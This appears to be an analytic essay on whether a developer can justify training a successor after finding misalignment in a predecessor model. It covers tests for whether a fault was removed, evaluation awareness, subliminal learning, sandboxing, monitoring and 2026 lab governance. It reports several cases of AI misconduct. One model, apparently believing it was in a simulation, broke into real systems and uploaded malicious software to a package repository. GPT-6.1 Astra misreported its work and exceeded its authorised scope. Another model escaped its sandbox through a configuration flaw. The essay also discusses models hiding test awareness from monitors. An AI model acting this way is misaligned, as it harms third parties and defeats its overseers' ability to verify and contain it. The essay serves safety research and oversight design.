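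These results are good, but they don't show that the remedies removed the faults. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, so some of the fault remained. Human researchers closed 20%, but they had one attempt and couldn't revise it. Chen and colleagues compared the treated models with untreated ones, not with models that never had the faults, and they had no known batch of bad training data from which to take cues. A method that confined deception to rare contexts could have passed all their tests. They also didn't check whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer planning to continue training from a treated model would most need to know.

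Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a real succession, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. But here the agent had been optimising the Petri score itself, so the result isn't a held-out test.

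The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title dropped "Reliably" and limited the claim to well-characterised failures. That limit matters here because researchers can't hold out a benchmark for a fault that no one has described.

### When the model suspects a test

Most of these methods rely on how a model behaves during testing. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise or suspect that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its misalignment is conditional on real use, and only a test realistic enough to pass for real use can reveal it.

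Conversely, a model can take a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository for Python packages, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

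Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The simulation can't show whether they would have held back on the real internet. If so, the 30% figure overestimates how often they would act harmfully there. But they might have convinced themselves that the real internet was simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

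A model's statements about its surroundings also don't settle whether training removed a behaviour or hid it. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did little to change the model's actions, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Varying the apparent realism this way is a useful check because it measures how much behaviour depends on the model's surroundings without relying on what the model says about them.

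Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. The company has since added one, but a model could still behave differently in another combination of circumstances that nobody has thought to test.

Evaluation awareness affects trigger searches, held-out evaluations and the parts of an audit that rely on talking to the model. It also affects relearning tests, because the developer judges the retrained model by its answers. Measurements of activations depend less on how the model behaves, but someone still has to choose the inputs. A remedy could make the problem worse if training rewarded the model for recognising tests. In their experiments on larger models and on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, Chen and colleagues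 rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness.

### What each test can rule out

The developer can rule out a block that operates outside the weights simply by switching it off and testing again. The table covers the other outcomes and assumes a suitable comparison model. A result is bad if misalignment is greater, returns faster or has a stronger internal signal than in the comparison model.

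| Test | What a bad result rules out | What a clean result rules out | What a clean result leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | Never acquired; removed | A sizeable effect under the cues tried | Confined to another cue |
| Relearning | Neither for certain, but the bad training probably left a trace | A much faster return on that kind of data | A faster return on other data; confined to a cue |
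| Persona directions | Neither for certain, but the bad training probably left a trace | A strong signal in the directions and contexts measured | Misalignment carried by other directions |
| Tail-risk estimation | Never acquired; removed | Lowered but still well above baseline, on the questions tested | Confined to other questions; a kind of harm the steering didn't bring out |
| Blind audit | Never acquired; removed | No outcome for certain, but a hidden fault becomes less likely | A fault the auditors missed |
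| Held-out evaluation | Never acquired; removed | An improvement limited to the designers' own tests | Confined to cues missing from the evaluation, including signs of real use |

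## The argument from a repaired predecessor to approval of the next run

Suppose a repaired predecessor passes a trigger search, a relearning test, a blind audit and every other test its developer can think of. The developer then knows a good deal about one model and wants permission to train a different one. Its argument has to run roughly like this:

1. The developer found the cause of the disqualifying finding.
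2. The remedy acts on that cause.
3. The disposition is absent from the treated model, not hidden in it.
4. The result carries over to the successor, which is larger and learns from different data.
5. The new run will apply the remedy, and the developer will check the model while the run proceeds.

Therefore the finding no longer blocks the run.

This conclusion removes one objection, and a reviewer may have others. It also depends on all five premises. If the reviewer is 90% confident of each, given the ones before it, they can be only 0.9⁵, or 59%, confident of all five. To reach 95% overall, they would need about 99% for each. Confidence of 59% is too low for the reviewer to rely on this argument alone, but it doesn't mean that the successor has a 41% chance of being misaligned, because a run can turn out well even when the argument for it was wrong.

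OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a good case for testing the premises because the company has found faults in the model and has a successor in mind. It scrapped the model's planned release in late September 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authorised scope by pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times by turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to put the same base model (normally the network as it stands after pretraining) through more reinforcement learning and make later GPT-6 models from it.

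### The cause and the remedy

Jain's remarks, as thezvi quotes them, describe the fault but not its cause. Perhaps the graders couldn't tell a true report of finished work from a false one, so both earned the same reward. Perhaps the tasks scored only completion, so a model that stopped to ask permission would lose reward. The base model may also have already had the tendency, in which case the next round of reinforcement learning would start with the same fault.

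OpenAI's September guidelines call for experiments to settle such questions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, reports that researchers should use targeted ablation or resampling to look for the root cause of serious misalignment. In an ablation, they leave a suspected cause out of training and see whether the behaviour goes away. In resampling, they run the model repeatedly from the same point, perhaps with one detail changed, and count how often the behaviour recurs.

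Ablations can mislead when a behavior has more than one cause. Suppose two batches of tasks are each enough to teach a model to misreport its work. If researchers remove only one batch, the model still learns to misreport from the other, so testing one batch at a time would lead them to conclude that neither matters. Ten suspect batches can be removed in 1,023 combinations, and testing them all on a frontier model would be too expensive. Researchers will mostly test a few likely combinations on small models, so even the first premise depends partly on results carrying over to a larger model.

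The choice of remedy depends on the answer. If the graders rewarded false reports, repairing them removes the cause. The scope problem is harder to fix. Suppose that pushing ahead without permission always completes the task and earns 1 point. If the model asks first, the user refuses half the time, and a refusal earns nothing, so asking earns 0.5 points on average. The developer can tune the grader to penalise overstepping. The Indian Express says OpenAI recommends a similar approach for models that try to exploit their environments. If the grader catches every unauthorised action, any penalty above 0.5 makes asking score higher on average. If it catches only 40% of them, the penalty has to exceed 1.25, and the model may learn which ones the grader misses.

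Inoculation prompting would suit this fault less well because training would still reward the model for exceeding its scope, and that habit is part of the finding. Steering against a malicious persona could miss the problem, because an agent can overstep its permissions without malice, out of eagerness to finish a task.

A remedy may also appear to work when something else, such as a different random seed, caused the improvement. The developer can check by restoring the old grader and retraining to see whether the problem returns.

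### Absence in a frontier model

Nearly all the tests for absence need a comparison model. Researchers working with small models can easily make one, but a frontier developer may have trained only the one model. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which is a sensible way to notice that something got worse but is less useful for judging a repair. A repaired model that matched GPT-6 Astra would still have any tendency to deceive that GPT-6 Astra has, and a reviewer would need separate grounds for accepting that level.

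The other difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Its September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise a test and setting blocking thresholds, though The Indian Express gives no figures for the thresholds.

If a model says in 30% of its answers that it suspects a test, and behaves well in all of those, the developer can discard them as uninformative. That would leave 560 of 800 clean answers and raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.375% to 0.54%. If the proportion passed some threshold, the developer would have to discount the entire evaluation and build a more realistic one.

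The weakness of a threshold for test awareness is that the developer can count only the suspicions the model expresses. A threshold also gives a team a reason to train the model to stop mentioning tests, which would lower the count without making the model less aware of them. OpenAI recommends hiding the model's written reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. A rule against training on signs of test awareness would serve the same purpose.

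### A larger model in new environments

OpenAI has warned that what justified trust in one generation of models may not be enough for a more capable one, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説*. In November, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, predicted that today's main methods of auditing alignment would get worse as models improve, and that models would recognise tests and training more often (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If he is right, the successor will be harder to examine than its predecessor.

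A developer can get some evidence about how the remedy will work on a larger model by applying it to models of several sizes. Suppose treated models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights give misaligned answers 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of the time. If the rate keeps doubling, a model with a trillion weights would give them 0.8% of the time. That forecast might be wrong, but the developer can check it early in the run. Finding no misaligned answers at any of the three sizes would be more reassuring, but it would make forecasting harder. With 800 answers per model, each true rate could still be as high as 0.375%, and the developer couldn't tell whether the rates were rising with size.

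The new run will also have new environments. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, 2% contain a flaw that rewards cheating, and the developer's review finds 95% of the flawed ones. Ten flawed environments would remain. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often they appear in training and how similar their exploits are, since a model that learns an exploit in one environment may try it in others.

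Even an unchanged environment can become faulty, because a successor that programs better may fool tests that its predecessor couldn't. An environment review is therefore valid only for models of roughly the ability the reviewers had in mind. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends having checkpoints from frontier runs attack its sandboxes to find gaps. Developers could have checkpoints attack the graders too.

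Knowing what caused the predecessor's misbehavior helps most when deciding whether to approve the next run. A developer who knows that the model learned to misreport its work wherever the grader accepted its account without checking can look for such graders in every new environment. Knowing only that task 4,112 had a broken test doesn't help the developer assess next year's tasks. If a remedy worked for unknown reasons, the developer has no such guide, however well the treated model appears to behave.

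### What a predecessor passes on

A successor that shares no weights with its predecessor can still inherit a fault if the predecessor writes the successor's training examples or grades its attempts. If GPT-6.1 Astra wrote sample reports for its successor, some might be dishonest, but a careful reviewer could find and delete those. Subliminal learning, the effect behind the owl-loving model's number lists, is harder to guard against because nothing in the data looks suspicious.

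Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and found that it generally requires the two models to start from the same base model. A toy model with only two weights shows why. Its bad training raised the first weight by 3 and the second by 4, and the number lists it writes depend on the sum of the two. A copy of the original model then trains on those lists. To match them, it has to raise the sum by 7, and ordinary training does this by raising both weights by 3.5. If the second weight also controls malice, training on the number lists makes the copy more malicious.

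More generally, let d be the change that bad training made to the predecessor's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs on the new training data. If the successor starts from the same weights, one small step of imitation, with squared error as the measure of mismatch, changes its weights by

s = η JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the predecessor's is d · s = η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. On average, then, the step moves the successor towards the predecessor or leaves it where it was, whatever the data is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. The result covers small changes and a single step, and an overlap in the weights doesn't guarantee that the successor picks up any particular trait. If the successor starts from different weights, the same step need not move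 it towards the predecessor at all.

OpenAI's plan to reuse the GPT-6.1 Astra base model would discard whatever reinforcement learning put into the weights. But hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base, so the misaligned version could still pass on its traits if the next run includes text it wrote. Filtering that text for dishonest content wouldn't help much. A developer could instead use text from a model with a different base, or from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared.

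In either case, the developer has to know where all its data came from. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, and undo its effects if necessary. Grading deserves as much attention as data, because a grader that tolerates deception will reward it in any successor, including one with an entirely different base.

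### Checking the run while it proceeds

Once the run starts, the developer can test the successor's checkpoints, watch for the old fault and stop the run if necessary, so it no longer relies only on evidence from other models. A reviewer could approve the first tenth of the run on weaker evidence than the whole run would need, then ask for new results before allowing more. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI uses signs of bad behaviour during reinforcement learning to decide whether to continue, correct or interrupt training.

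Checks like these need a stopping rule that the developer sets in advance. Without one, a team that has spent months on a run may explain away each bad result. If the rule is to stop whenever more than 1% of answers are misaligned, about 300 answers from each checkpoint give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at that rate. Passing the checks is weaker evidence if the developer has repeatedly stopped, adjusted and resumed the run until the warnings ceased, because this may have selected for faults that the checks don't detect, as happened with some of the penalties for reward hacking.

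Live monitoring is aimed more at dangerous actions than at dispositions. Under the rules OpenAI described after its August pause, a flag alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. The company required this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

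Monitors also need updating as models change. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes one of the gaps that researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI found in how companies oversee their internal coding agents. When a new model arrives, the monitor keeps applying rules made for the old one until someone revises them. A model changes continually during a training run, so this gap could reopen many times.

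### Three positions on what is enough

People who accept all of this can still disagree about which premises matter, and some would settle for clean behaviour on broad tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers explained how it works, and for much of that time trials were a better guide than theories. Theories of misalignment also have a mixed record. Under the character explanation of inoculation, documents praising reward hacking should have protected a model, but they made it worse. An explanation covers only one fault, while tests can also catch others whose causes nobody has thought of. And if developers had to understand every failure before continuing, the cautious ones might never train anything, leaving only less cautious developers to build models.

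For this to work, the tests have to be very broad. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, where a user can change the context gradually over a long conversation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. The aspirin comparison is also limited, because a pharmacy sells the same drug that passed the trials, while a successor is a different model from the one that passed the tests.

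That difference is the best argument for requiring a demonstrated cause and mechanism. Test results from the predecessor are evidence about the successor only if there is a reason to expect the two to behave alike. A developer has such a reason if it can show what produced the fault, that the remedy stops it from doing so, and that the same conditions will hold in the new run. It also knows which changes to the training recipe would invalidate the argument. A developer with only clean tests has to treat every change as a possible problem or ignore them all.

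This requirement may be impossible to meet. Researchers still disagree about why inoculation works in small models, even though they can run as many controls as they like on them. They may never produce enough examples of a rare fault, such as the strange instructions in OpenAI's summaries, to establish its cause. Even if they explained the old fault, a successor could develop a new one from a different cause.

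A third group would allow a run even if the disposition remains, provided the developer can contain and monitor the model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats strong control measures as a separate kind of safety argument from the argument that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer can contain a model without knowing what it is disposed to do. Suppose a run has ten million attempts and one in 100,000 includes a dangerous action, for a total of 100 dangerous actions. If the sandbox stops 99% of them and monitors catch 99% of the rest in time, the expected number that do harm is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01. The developer can check both percentages by attacking its own systems, which is easier than proving that a trait is absent.

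This calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently. If half the actions that get past the sandbox also evade the monitors, because both depend on the same mistaken assumption, the expected number rises to 0.5. OpenAI's experience shows that sandboxes can fail. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was tightening its sandboxes and network access. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which describes the incident, adds that OpenAI had concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

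The table shows how a strict supporter of each position might rule on three invented cases.

| Evidence | Broad tests | Cause and mechanism | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean on all tests, cause unknown, weak sandbox | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cause found and repaired, some misalignment left under a rare cue, weak sandbox | Refuse | Approve retraining from before the fault | Refuse |
| Misaligned on some tests, cause unknown, strong sandbox and monitoring | Refuse | Refuse | Approve the run but not the model's release |

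Supporters of containment ask whether the run itself will do harm, while the other two groups ask what kind of model it will produce. A reviewer could agree with them about the run and still object to training a model that the developer may never be able to use safely. Containment may justify starting the run, but the developer will need an answer about the model's disposition soon after it ends. IT之家 reports that when OpenAI's staff start using a model internally, it can reach more of the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment.

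The other two groups disagree about how well results from one model predict another's behavior. If the developer continues from the treated weights with nearly the same data, broad tests of the predecessor are fairly direct evidence about the successor, and an explanation of the cause adds less. The further the successor departs from its predecessor, the more the argument depends on that explanation. For a new base model with new environments, it would be hard to justify relying on clean tests of the predecessor alone.

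### How companies decided in 2026

OpenAI's pauses show what has cleared runs in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company ended the August hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run on the 28th. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The changes that IT之家 describes are mostly to containment. Frontier models no longer train with live internet access, they work behind several layers of isolation, and a "Control Room" system can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. This approach is an example of the third position. It was a reasonable response to an escape, but stronger containment doesn't show that a model is no longer inclined to seek access to what is outside.

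OpenAI also did not say beforehand what would be enough. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that the company's review goes to its Safety and Security Committee but that OpenAI has never published the standard the review applies. The post argues that even if people followed the process perfectly, outsiders would learn nothing from the result.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said this decision had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The delay is therefore not an example of a finding that blocked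 a run.

卜 reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the safety case, and each can veto the run. Before that, someone from another team writes a dissent, in which they look for flaws in the argument and independently estimate the risk, and the training team has to reply. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company should start planning to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should publish its conclusions. OpenAI said it was still putting these measures into practice.

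A few months earlier, Oxford and SaferAI researchers had found that published safety frameworks named nobody with the power to pause a model, Help Net Security reports. The three vetoes are an improvement, but company executives hold all of them, and thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a successor on a new base model could go through all of pretraining before they applied.

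The published accounts of the guidelines describe the subjects that a safety case should address, but they give no failure rate, number of tests or standard of proof that would let a run proceed after a disqualifying finding. Similarly, OpenAI has said which faults kept it from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, but apparently not what evidence would be needed before the next model from that base is trained or released.

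In November OpenAI described safety reviews throughout a model's life. It divides its safeguards into those for research, where it contains models in sandboxes, those for internal deployment, where it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and those for external deployment. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had already written in September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal use. Such an evaluation comes after training and determines who may use the model, so it can't settle whether the developer should have started the run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, likewise applies to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

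Outside assessors may fill part of the gap. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, another of the four, will assess four claims that thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

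- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong evaluations don't bring out such subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first is a claim about cause, the middle two are about behaviour, and the last is about monitoring, so Apollo's work draws on all three positions. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for those conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. But these are assessments, and the agreement, as thezvi describes it, doesn't give Apollo the power to stop a run.

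Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also names decision-makers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the current version as giving veto points over big advances in capability to the chief executive, a second senior officer, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. He also thinks very little in it is binding, since the company can change the text at any time. Capability triggers like these are typical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, and the policies in its original survey all used capability thresholds. Such thresholds can miss a disqualifying finding, because a model can become more deceptive without crossing one.

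OpenAI's latest proposal has the same limitation. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, called for industry-wide limits. Anews reports in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations to decide when a model reaches a threshold.

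Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because it depends on the average prediction error per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 14 units, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 28. The first averages 0.70 units of error per token and the second 0.50, so the second wrongly looks more capable. Davidmanheim raises this objection about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word. Dividing the total error by the length of the text would fix this problem, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI's figures come from internal code, which outsiders can't check.

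The proposal builds on Pachocki's November essay. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that the essay didn't specify the first limit or when it would take effect. InfoCom adds that Altman and Brockman didn't say how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play. So the proposal doesn't yet specify who decides or what counts as passing, and a developer below the first limit could train a successor to a misaligned model without having to show anything. Frontier laboratories currently "largely set their own rules," as Lehane put it, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which thezvi reports may be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. That body would be an obvious place to set out what clears a finding.
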